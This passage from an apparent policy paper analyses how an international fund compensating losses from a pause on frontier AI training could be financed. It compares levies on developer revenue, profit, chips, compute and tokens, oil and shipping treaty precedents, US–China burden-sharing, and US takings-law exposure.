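| Chip purchases | Chip sellers and customs officers | The state where the seller or buyer is | Shrinks sharply |
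| Training computation | Cloud companies and the agency's inspectors | The developer's home state, or the agency | Almost disappears |
| Tokens (units of text a model processes) | Cloud companies and auditors | The state where the user is | Remains while people use existing models |

### Revenue

Revenue is the simplest base for a charge, because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. Two developers have published or leaked recent figures. Anthropic's annual run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

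Run rates can overstate a company's revenue, so the table also uses actual sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Levy rate | Raised from third-quarter sales, times four ($bn a year) | Raised from latest run rates ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
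| 1% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 13.1 |

Even the 10 per cent levy would cover only about an eighth of the illustrative fund. To cover all of it, the two companies would have to pay between 76 and 93 per cent of their revenue.

Other developers would add to these sums, but it is hard to say by how much. Google's AI income is mixed in with the other revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. A 10 per cent levy on Alphabet's total revenue would raise over $40 billion, three times as much as the same levy on Anthropic and OpenAI together, but it would also tax search advertisements. If the levy covered only AI products, Google could give its models away inside other services and report little AI revenue. The amount raised could therefore depend more on how a taxable sale is defined than on the rate.

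The two companies also count sales differently. Dina notes that Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Under a levy on reported revenue, OpenAI would pay less than Anthropic for the same sale. The agreement would have to define revenue as what the final customer pays.

Without a pause, the two companies might grow enough for a levy to fill the fund. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the companies' combined sales grew another eightfold, a 10 per cent levy would be enough. A pause would make that growth much less likely. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue has barely moved since September, largely because its newest model disappointed customers, which suggests that growth depends heavily on better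 models. This evidence is limited, however, because OpenAI's customers could switch to a rival's newer model, and under a pause no rival would have one.

### Profit and the Windfall Clause

The best-known earlier proposal for charging AI developers is based on profit. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The clause was meant for profits that only a transformative breakthrough could produce, such as profits above 1 per cent of world output. The promise costs a company little up front, since no company knows whether it will ever earn that much.

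One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion in 2026. Even a trigger a tenth as high would be well above the annual revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI. More fundamentally, a pause is meant to prevent the breakthrough that would produce the windfall, so a clause that pays out only after that breakthrough would contribute nothing to a fund compensating the companies and countries that forgo it.

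An ordinary profit levy would have no such trigger, but it would still raise very little. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over those two quarters, a 20 per cent levy on operating profit would have raised $195 million from the two companies, all of it from Anthropic in the second quarter.

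Profit is also easier to dispute than revenue. Nolan gives three results for Anthropic's third quarter: an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion (mostly an accounting charge on its convertible notes), and a profit of about 15 per cent of sales if share-based pay and a charitable programme are excluded. All three figures are legitimate, but a levy on profit would turn the choice between them into a dispute over billions of dollars. Multinational companies can also shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and patents to affiliates there.

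A pause might make developers more profitable for a while, because they would stop paying for frontier training and could keep selling their existing models. But they have already committed to buying computing capacity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. This averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with current sales of $81 billion. If a pause held Anthropic's revenue near today's level and its suppliers refused to renegotiate, it would have no profit to tax.

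### Chip purchases and training runs

A levy on chip purchases could fill the illustrative fund at a moderate rate, at least until the pause began. If the world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026 was 3.3 times the total a year earlier, buyers had added about 31 million. A levy of roughly $3,300 on each would then have raised $100 billion. That rate is about a tenth of the price of an H100 in 2025, though a larger fraction of what the same computing power costs now. The levy would be fairly easy to collect because a few companies sell most of the chips and customs officers already record shipments.

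The levy would raise less just when the fund needed the money. Companies are buying chips partly to train models that a pause would forbid, and partly to meet the demand they expect from models not yet built. If purchases fell by 90 per cent, the same levy would raise $10 billion. Buyers would also rush to place orders before it took effect.

Governments could avoid both problems with a yearly charge on installed chips, which would be the compute-based rule applied to companies instead of states. But many of the largest chip owners are cloud companies that rent out their capacity. They would pay the charge, then try to recover it from developers and other customers.

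Taxing training computation comes closest to taxing the danger itself, and it would suit a government that wanted to slow frontier AI without banning anything. But it would raise almost no money during a pause. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the largest run allowed under MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations would take about 690,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. Even a 100 per cent tax would need about 72,000 such runs a year to raise $100 billion.

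A training tax would not raise much before the pause either. At the same prices, a run a thousand times larger than the cap would cost about $1.4 billion, and a 10 per cent tax on it would bring in $140 million.

### Taxing tokens

People would keep using existing models during a pause, so a tax on use would still raise money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes such a tax, but to replace the income tax that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers often charge business customers by the token. The proposed tax is a surcharge at the point of sale. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 per cent, the developer owes the government 10 cents.

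The cloud company that runs the model would act as the go-between for the developer and the tax authority, and would check the count in up to three stages:

1. **Black-box audit.** The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records, without seeing the inside of the model.
2. **Norm rate.** If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
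3. **White-box audit.** As a last resort, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so a tax introduced today would need the third, which developers would probably resist to protect their trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless rate the tax's auditability as "high", which seems optimistic. A developer can split the same text into more or fewer tokens, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees.

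Research on billing fraud could help tax inspectors check token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez describe an auditor who sends a provider successive queries and accumulates evidence about its token counts. They prove that the method always detects misreporting eventually and has a high probability of clearing an honest provider. A per-token tax would give providers a reason to underreport tokens, whereas per-token billing rewards overreporting. Inspectors could exploit this conflict by comparing the counts a developer reports to its customers with those on its tax returns.

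Much of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, the inspector needs to know only the amount of the bill, not the number of tokens. A token tax on metered sales is then a sales tax on AI, and it cannot raise more than a revenue levy at the same rate. Token counts matter for services without a metered bill, such as free chatbots, flat subscriptions and models a company runs for itself.

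The proposal would also exempt businesses that use AI to make something else, to avoid discouraging investment. Consumption taxes normally include such an exemption, but here it would remove a large part of the tax base, since Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. A compensation fund would probably have to tax business use as well.

A government could tax computation instead of tokens, charging for all the operations that chips perform in training or use. Irwin and colleagues accept that this would be easier to audit, and they are open to combining the two taxes. They prefer a token tax because governments could set different rates for different models, and because efficiency gains would erode a computation tax. If a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, its computation tax halves while its token tax stays the same, although the text is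 worth just as much to the user.

This erosion would be slower under a pause that also restricted efficiency research, as MIRI's drafts do. The paper also criticizes computation taxes for discouraging innovation, but that is hardly a drawback in an agreement meant to stop frontier training. A computation tax therefore looks better under a pause than it does in the paper, especially since inspectors would already be monitoring the chips.

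The same inspectors could help apply the token tax to companies that download an open model and run it on their own hardware, where no cloud provider counts the tokens. For these cases, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

*A veto by the AI powers.* Irwin and colleagues take seriously the objection that the United States and China could block a token tax. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues argue that a coalition of willing countries would be harder to bully than a single country, and they cite the EU's data protection law and AI Act, which both went ahead despite American opposition.

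A coalition could tax AI use on its own territory. But digital services taxes are a closer precedent than those laws, because a token tax would take companies' money rather than regulate them. Under a pause, the AI powers also wouldn't need to threaten anyone with tariffs. The agreement couldn't work unless they signed it, so they could refuse the levy during the negotiations.

### Who finally bears the levy

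Companies often don't bear the taxes they pay. A developer can raise its prices so that its customers bear the levy. If it absorbs the levy instead, its profits fall, and so does the profit tax it pays at home. Its home government, though not listed as a payer, then bears part of the levy.

Suppose developers pay a levy of R, pass on a fraction p of it in higher prices, and are taxed on profits at rate t in their home country. If they can deduct the levy as a business expense, customers bear pR, the home treasury bears t(1 − p)R and shareholders bear (1 − t)(1 − p)R. The table applies these formulas to a $10 billion levy on profitable American developers, using the 21 per cent federal tax rate and assuming that half of sales are abroad.

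| Passed on in prices | Customers abroad ($bn) | American customers ($bn) | US Treasury ($bn) | Shareholders ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 3.95 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A company that is losing money owes no profit tax, so the treasury covers its share of the levy later or never, and shareholders bear that part instead. If the US government let developers subtract the levy from their tax bills rather than from their profits, the treasury could bear all of it.

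How much of a charge developers could pass on to customers is uncertain. Competition currently holds prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Developers could pass on a charge more easily if all of them had to pay it rather than just one, although free downloadable models would limit price increases. A pause might give the leading companies more power over prices, because customers could no longer wait for a better model from a competitor. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could shut out users who can barely afford AI now.

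A levy on American developers might therefore take much of its money from people in Brazil or Japan, whose governments had never agreed to contribute. This weakens the claim that a levy makes the developers pay, though some would say that these people should pay because they use the products.

### The companies that pay are also losing

Frontier developers would be among the biggest losers from a pause. A levy would increase their losses, so a fund that tried to compensate them in full would have to pay the levy back to them.

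Let L be the developers' loss from the pause and φ the fraction of the levy that they and their shareholders bear. A levy that raises F makes their total loss L + φF. If the whole fund goes to compensating them,

F = L + φF, so F = L ÷ (1 − φ)

A levy can compensate developers only with money that ultimately comes from somebody else. If the developers lose $100 billion and bear half the levy, the fund has to collect $200 billion to cover both their loss and their share of the levy. If they bear four-fifths, it has to collect $500 billion. If they bear all of it, no fund is large enough, because each extra dollar of compensation comes from the same companies.

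Charging developers would not be circular if the money went to others who lose from a pause, such as construction workers, towns that built power lines for data centres, or countries that miss out on the benefits of better AI. Governments could still decide to help their own developers, but that would put the cost back on taxpayers.

There is also a reasonable argument for charging developers even though they would lose from a pause. A ban on training better models would protect companies that already have good ones from new competitors. This protection would account for part of their earnings during a pause, and a levy on the use of existing models would recover some of that money for the public. However, the argument justifies a levy only to the extent that developers stay solvent. OpenAI already spends more than twice what it earns, and a 10 per cent levy would add about $1 billion to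 its quarterly loss. Investors now cover those losses because they hope for growth, and they might stop if a pause removed that prospect.

Starting the levy before the pause would help a little. Three years of a 10 per cent levy at current run rates would raise $39 billion, which would sustain the illustrative fund for less than five months.

### The fund that oil companies pay for

Industry levies under a treaty can work well. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) have operated for more than 45 years, and their *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes them as "funded by oil industry, managed by governments". The main one, the 1992 Fund, had 122 member states in November 2025, according to *The IOPC Funds*, a report on that month's meetings.

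Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. Each government reports the names and tonnages of the companies on its territory. The member states then decide how much money the fund needs. Its director divides that amount by the total tonnage to get a rate and invoices the companies directly. According to the IOPC Funds, a government is liable for its companies' contributions only if it volunteers to be. National law makes the debt enforceable. In Britain, for example, the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* makes the importer liable for imported oil and the receiver liable for any other oil.

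Companies nearly always pay what the 1992 Fund levies, and only 0.42 per cent of the total is unpaid, according to IOPC Funds (2025). When a fund for a particular spill has money left over, the contributors get it back in proportion to what they paid. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, companies paid in £118 million and later got £51.2 million back. A compensation fund for a pause could refund any surplus in the same way, since nobody would know the losses in advance.

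Countries still argue over shares when a levy falls on industry. Companies in India receive about 17 per cent of the oil, although India's share of the UN scale is 1.1 per cent. When a supplementary fund for larger claims first collected money in 2006, Japan accounted for almost 32 per cent of the oil. The treaty capped Japan's contributions at 20 per cent and charged companies elsewhere for the difference, much as the UN does for the United States. The cap lapsed in 2010, after the scheme had grown to cover more oil.

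The model would be much harder to apply to AI developers. The 1992 Fund's total levy in November 2025 was £34.5 million, according to the *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*, or about 2.4 pence a tonne. Oil sells for hundreds of pounds a tonne, so the levy is less than 0.01 per cent of its value, and oil companies have little reason to fight it. They also continue trading after a spill, and the people they compensate are mostly fishermen, hoteliers and governments with polluted coastlines. A pause fund would take a large part of a few companies' income while shutting down part of their business. If Anthropic alone refused to pay, a levy on the two developers would lose more than 60 per cent of its revenue.

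Neither AI power is a full member of the 1992 Fund. The United States runs its own oil spill fund, and China takes part only for Hong Kong. Oil importers elsewhere could set up the Fund without them, but an AI pause needs both countries.

### Shipping's contested carbon charge

The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, has been trying to create a much larger industry levy. Its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. Ships whose fuel caused too many emissions would have had to buy "remedial units", with the price depending on how far they missed their targets. The money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions and saw even this plan as a compromise, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

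A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked formal adoption in October 2025, and members put off the decision for a year. They put it off again on 4 December 2026, when a committee meeting in London ended without a vote. Most countries backed the core design, including the fund, but a handful prevented agreement, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the delay, saying that forcing a decision would have made the rules harder to carry out.

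Members did agree on an outline for a weaker package, and they will negotiate its text in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. One option in the outline, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let shipping companies invest in clean projects, and potentially earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. One delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how this would work, and that small island states would be the last to benefit. AI developers could ask for something similar, such as credit for their own safety research or for converting training centres to permitted uses. Granting that credit would leave the fund with less money to cover anyone else's losses.

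Opponents have also attacked the legal basis of the charge. IMO members are trying to add it to an existing annex of the treaty on pollution from ships. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations argue the annex does not cover mandatory contributions. A pause agreement could avoid that dispute by stating in its original text that the fund may charge companies, what the charge is calculated on, and how members can change the rate. If negotiators left the charge for later, a government that had already secured the restraints it wanted from rivals would have little reason to agree to it.

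## Would the leading AI power be paying itself?

Every rule discussed so far would raise a large part of its money from the United States, either from the government or from American companies. The United States would probably also have the largest claim on the fund, so some of the money would return to the country it came from.

A state with a share s of the fund pays that share of every claim, including its own. Of every $100 that the fund paid the United States, the country would itself provide $22 under the UN scale and $72 under a charge on compute, and other states would provide the rest. The leading AI power would therefore be mostly paying itself under a compute charge, but under the UN scale it would receive a real transfer from other countries, nearly all of them poorer. We should check whether the United States would in fact lose most before asking whether anyone should agree to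 that transfer.

### Does the United States have the most to lose?

American companies have the largest spending plans. Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on US data centres by 2029, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The report also lists a $138 billion Chinese state fund. Announcements are poor evidence of spending, and the range for Stargate is very wide.

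The gap in revenue is larger and better documented. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It also expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a pause cuts the sales of developers and chip designers by similar percentages in every country, American companies will lose most of the revenue.

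The technical lead is much smaller. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in performance rankings as of March 2026, and US and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the lead at around seven months. Both figures can be right, since a lead of several months may produce only a small difference in scores.

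A pause might also protect that lead. An American model seven months ahead on the day of the halt would still be ahead ten years later. Followers would give up their chance to catch up, and that loss would not appear in any company's accounts.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal think tank LawAI, develops this argument from Beijing's side. Because US export controls leave China with fewer chips, its best hope is to find better algorithms. If China agreed to restrict that research while the export controls stayed in place, it would give up its only way to take the lead and could remain in second place permanently. LawAI concludes that such a deal would be worse for China than racing, and that an agreement would probably require parity, with China able to buy chips on equal terms. The paper is about slowing development, but the logic applies even more strongly to a full pause.

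Who loses most therefore depends partly on whether the agreement keeps the chip controls. If it does, the United States keeps its position and China bears a loss that doesn't show up in revenue figures. If the controls are lifted, Nvidia gains a large market, but the United States gives up an advantage it has worked hard to keep.

How well inspectors enforce the pause also matters. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, points out that any computing power inspectors miss becomes more useful as algorithms improve. One of his main worries is that restraint could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. A government that shares this worry will count a possible loss of military standing among the harms of a pause, and no fund could credibly price that loss.

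Some of the growth that American companies would claim to have lost might not have happened even without a pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share of the world's compute over the next few years, but that scaling further would then require "an economic transformation". Companies' claims would be badly inflated if they assumed that recent growth would have continued throughout a pause of several decades.

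The premise is therefore probably right about income, but it may well be wrong about strategic position, at least if the agreement left the export controls unchanged.

### Dollars lost and shares of GDP lost

The examples below assume, for illustration, that a pause costs the United States $70 billion a year, China $15 billion and all other states together $15 billion. This split roughly matches where the compute is. The followers' share would be larger if their lost chances counted for more.

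These losses equal 0.22 per cent of projected 2026 GDP for the United States, 0.07 per cent for China and 0.02 per cent for the rest of the world. The United States would still lose the most, but some economies in the rest of the world are much more exposed than the average suggests.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a state that could lose a larger share of its economy than the United States. Its exports rose 44.2 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, to $574.3 billion (Chatterjee 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). Data-processing machines, a category that includes AI servers, made up 33.5 per cent of them, or about $290 billion at an annual rate. If a pause cut those sales by a tenth, and a third of the lost sales would have been income for Taiwanese companies and workers, Taiwan would lose nearly $10 billion a year. That is about 1 per cent of its roughly $1 trillion economy,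 more than four times the share assumed for the United States. It is also almost two-thirds of the $15 billion assumed for all other states, so that figure may be too low.

Taiwan is not a UN member, so it has no share on the UN scale, and Beijing would object to any clause that treated it as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory, and a fund could copy that arrangement.

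A fund could also direct money to exposed economies by paying only for losses above a fixed fraction of GDP, like the excess on an insurance policy. If the fraction were 0.1 per cent, China could claim nothing, but the United States could still claim $38 billion. At 0.25 per cent, neither could claim, while Taiwan could still recover most of its loss.

### The rules side by side

The table applies the assumed losses to several combinations of who pays and who may claim. The fund repays every eligible loss in full. Some rows do not sum to zero because of rounding.

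| Who pays | Who may claim | Size of fund ($bn) | United States, net ($bn) | China, net ($bn) | Others, net ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by UN scale | All | 100 | +48.0 | −5.0 | −43.0 |
| All, by UN scale | All but the US | 30 | −6.6 | +9.0 | −2.4 |
| All, by UN scale | All, but the US only up to its dues | 38.5 | 0 | +7.3 | −7.3 |
| All, by UN scale | All but the US and China | 15 | −3.3 | −3.0 | +6.3 |
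| All, by GDP | All | 100 | +44.3 | −1.7 | −42.5 |
| All, by GDP | All but the US | 30 | −7.7 | +10.0 | −2.3 |
| All, by compute | All | 100 | −2.0 | +5.0 | −3.0 |
| All, by compute | All but the US | 30 | −21.6 | +12.0 | +9.6 |
| US and China only, in their UN ratio | All | 100 | +17.6 | −32.6 | +15.0 |
| US and China only, in their UN ratio | All but the US | 30 | −15.7 | +0.7 | +15.0 |

Keeping the UN scale but barring the American claim costs the United States $54.6 billion a year. If everyone may claim, switching from the UN scale to GDP costs it $3.7 billion, and switching to compute, the most drastic change of payment rule in the table, costs it $50 billion. The states other than the two AI powers also gain slightly more from barring the American claim ($40.6 billion) than from the switch to compute ($40 billion).

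The reason is simple. If ℓ is the leader's loss and s its share of the fund, barring its claim costs it

(1 − s) × ℓ

If the leading power is ineligible, it loses the compensation but no longer has to pay its own share of it. With a small s and a large ℓ, nearly the whole claim is at stake, so diplomats would be wrong to spend months negotiating the scale of shares and then leave eligibility to a drafting committee.

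Each party is likely to favour whichever rule suits it. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser (2015) imagines a pasture shared by three sheep farmers and the owner of an elephant that eats more than half the grass. One farmer says that his animals eat least, another that his sheep are more productive, and the elephant's owner that the whole local economy depends on his animal. Each of them can cite a principle, but nobody cuts back and the pasture dies. If the farmers were alike, an equal split would be obvious and hard to argue with, but no split stands out when they differ this much.

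If every state could claim compensation, the United States would do best under the UN scale and worst under a compute charge. China would do best under the compute charge and worst if it and the United States paid alone. Other states would do best if those two paid alone and worst under the UN scale. Each could make a respectable fairness argument for the rule it prefers.

These results depend on the assumed $70 billion. The next table shows them for other values, with total losses still at $100 billion and the remainder split equally between China and the other states.

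| American loss ($bn) | UN scale, all may claim | GDP, all may claim | Compute, all may claim | UN scale, US may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +18.0 | +14.3 | −32.0 | −13.2 |
| 55 | +33.0 | +29.3 | −17.0 | −9.9 |
| 70 | +48.0 | +44.3 | −2.0 | −6.6 |
| 85 | +63.0 | +59.3 | +13.0 | −3.3 |

The figures are America's net position in billions of dollars. Under the UN scale, the United States is a net recipient whenever it bears more than 22 per cent of the world's losses, so even a sceptic who thinks the pause would halve America's loss by freezing its lead should expect it to be a net recipient. Under the compute charge, the switch between paying and receiving comes at 72 per cent, too close to the assumed share to tell which the United States would do. Under the UN scale, China would be a net recipient if the American loss were below $60 billion and a net payer if it were above. Beijing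 therefore has a financial reason, besides any strategic one, to argue that the pause would hurt China badly.

### Should the leader be able to claim?

**Paying the leader in full** treats a lost dollar the same whichever state loses it. It also directs money to where the risk is, because a halt that leaves out the leading AI power achieves little. Other states might reasonably regard $43 billion a year as the price of the leader's participation, which is what they most want.

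The distribution is hard to defend, though. Income per head is about $91,000 in the United States and about $11,000 in the world outside the two AI powers. Under the UN scale, people in those other countries would pay almost $7 a year each on average so that the United States, the country that did most to create the danger, could receive about $138 for each American. The US claim would be the largest and also the least certain, since most of it would be for income from models that nobody had built. The United States would keep 78 cents of every extra dollar it claimed, so overstating its loss by a tenth would bring in $5.5 billion a year.

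Excluding the leader from compensation removes this claim and shrinks the fund from $100 billion to $30 billion. This exclusion is consistent with both the ability-to-pay and contributor-pays rules. The United States would still receive some compensation in kind if the pause preserved its lead.

But the United States would then bear $76.6 billion a year, more than if there were no fund. On the assumed losses, the United States would pay a net $6.6 billion and the states other than China would together pay a net $2.4 billion, while China would receive a net $9 billion. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving a treaty under which Americans stop their AI programme and send money to China for stopping a smaller one. Barring both powers from claiming compensation would avoid this. The fund would fall to $15 billion, and each power would pay about $3 billion a year towards other countries'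 losses.

A rule that excludes "the leading AI power" also needs a test for which state that is. The United States clearly leads in compute and revenue, but the top place in the performance rankings has changed hands repeatedly. A large penalty should not depend on a 2.7 per cent gap in performance, so naming the excluded states in the treaty would be safer, though cruder.

**Offsetting the leader's claim against its dues** would work like a tax credit that can reduce a bill to zero but never produces a refund. The United States would pay nothing and receive nothing. Without the cap at zero, it would receive the $48 billion difference between its claim and its dues, which would leave it with the same net amount as full compensation.

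Under the UN scale, this offset is equivalent to compensating the United States for about 12 per cent of its loss. The share is small, but unlike the other arrangements, this one only requires inspectors and accountants to agree that the American loss exceeds the dues of about $8.5 billion. That would be much easier than establishing whether the loss is $70 billion or $50 billion.

The main argument against the offset is that it does little for the United States, the state whose halt matters most. It would leave the country $6.6 billion better off than exclusion would, against a loss of $70 billion. China would still be a net recipient, at the expense of countries such as Japan and Germany. The cap also has almost no effect when the leader's dues are very large. Under the compute charge, American dues would be $72 billion, more than the loss, so the credit would cover the entire loss, as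 full compensation would.

The offset looks like the best starting point of the three, because it avoids both a large payment to the richest country and a payment from that country to its rival. Negotiators who needed to offer more could add cash for losses that can be documented, such as abandoned data centres. If $20 billion of the American loss were documented and other states' claims stayed the same, the United States would receive a net $9 billion, China $5 billion, and the rest would pay $14 billion.

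### Why the largest gainer might pay for everyone

These answers assume that the leader needs persuading, but an economic argument implies that it might pay for the whole pause itself. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tried to explain why large members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence than small ones. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent.

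Their explanation uses two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose each unit of defence costs $10 billion and protects both countries. Little Atlantis is half the size of Big Atlantis and values each unit half as much.

| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis ($bn) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 20 |
| 2nd | 24 | 12 |
| 3rd | 12 | 6 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 |

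If each country acted alone, Big Atlantis would buy three units and Little Atlantis two. As allies, they share whatever either one buys. Big Atlantis still wants three units, and once it has bought them, a fourth would be worth only $4 billion to Little Atlantis, which therefore buys nothing. Big Atlantis pays the full $30 billion and receives two-thirds of the benefit. The allies also end up with too little defence, because the fourth unit is worth $12 billion to them together but neither will buy it alone.

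The result is less extreme when countries feel the strain of what they have already spent, but the larger ally's share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception for all-out war and periods of exceptional insecurity. Britain, for example, did not cut back its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

In a pause, the United States is in Big Atlantis's position. At $10 million a life, lowering the yearly risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.5 billion to Americans. A reduction of 20 in a million would offset the assumed American loss of $70 billion, not counting any medical benefits that the pause delays. At 29 in a million, or about one in 35,000, the United States would gain even if it also covered every other country's loss. A president who believed a pause would reduce the risk that much would not need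 compensation and might offer to fund everyone else. Other governments would suspect this and have little reason to pay the United States.

Washington could answer by playing down the danger, which would be easy for a government that already doubts it. The comparison with an alliance is also flawed, because one country can buy more missiles for an alliance by itself, while the safety from a pause depends on every capable state stopping. The United States could offer to cover China's loss but could not make China accept.

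The historical evidence is also mixed. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, concludes that economic size had stopped predicting contributions to international organisations by the 1970s, and that members' particular incentives explain more. In the Gulf War, the United States led the campaign and its allies paid most of the cost. Zeckhauser recalls that he and Olson were asked for an argument that would get NATO allies to pay more, and that their superiors were very disappointed to learn they should have expected the existing pattern of contributions.

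### When the leader shares technology

A leader could also compensate its rivals with technology instead of money. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when a leading state would share discoveries with a follower to stop it from racing. They compare the idea to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

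In the model, two states compete over many rounds. In each round a state may fund research, which can bring a discovery but can also cause an accident that harms both. Neither knows how many discoveries separate them from transformative AI. The state that reaches it first gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

The leader and the follower could agree that the follower does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, the follower gets knowledge for free, and accidents are rarer because only one side is experimenting. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

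In one worked case, the bargain holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the lead is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it keeps its discoveries to itself. The results change under other assumptions about the rewards from ordinary AI advances. If those rewards are small, a distant follower gives up or accepts a deal, and if they are very large, no lead prevents a race.

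Stafford and Trager argue that sharing knowledge would often persuade a rival to stop racing when cash would not. A leader that keeps researching while it pays its rival will eventually be too far ahead for the rival to catch up, and will then have no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment would also fail, because the rival could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough that its threat to resume racing stays credible.

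Under an AI pause, unlike in this model, the leader stops too. The gap does not grow, so the follower's threat does not fade and annual payments become more believable. The warning about a single payment still applies, and equally to money that other states pay the leader.

Under a pause, the leader could still share access to existing models, chips for permitted uses and safety methods. Sharing would reduce the total losses, which cash payments only redistribute. Suppose the United States gave other countries access that cut their losses by $10 billion a year, at almost no cost to itself. Under the UN scale with full compensation, the fund would shrink to $90 billion. The United States would be $2.2 billion better off, and the other states together would be $7.8 billion better off.

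The United States would mainly lose strategic advantage, since sharing the technology would erode the lead that a pause would otherwise preserve. Sharing would also be legally complicated because the technology belongs to companies. Washington would have to buy it, persuade them to hand it over, or force them to.

### What Washington could owe its own companies

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and a treaty would not exempt the government from it. Developers could therefore sue over a pause, and the US government might owe them money even if it received nothing from the compensation fund.

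The clearest takings are seizures. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) called this an obvious violation, citing a Supreme Court case in which even a cable box on a landlord's roof counted as a taking. The post also acknowledges legitimate arguments for restricting dangerous uses of AI. A pause would be much closer to such a restriction than to a seizure, since developers would keep their shares, chips and existing models.

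Restrictions can still count as takings. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts decide. A rule that destroys all economically beneficial use of a property is normally a taking, although judges disagree on whether this test applies to property other than land. In other cases, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment expectations, and whether the government's action resembles a classic seizure.

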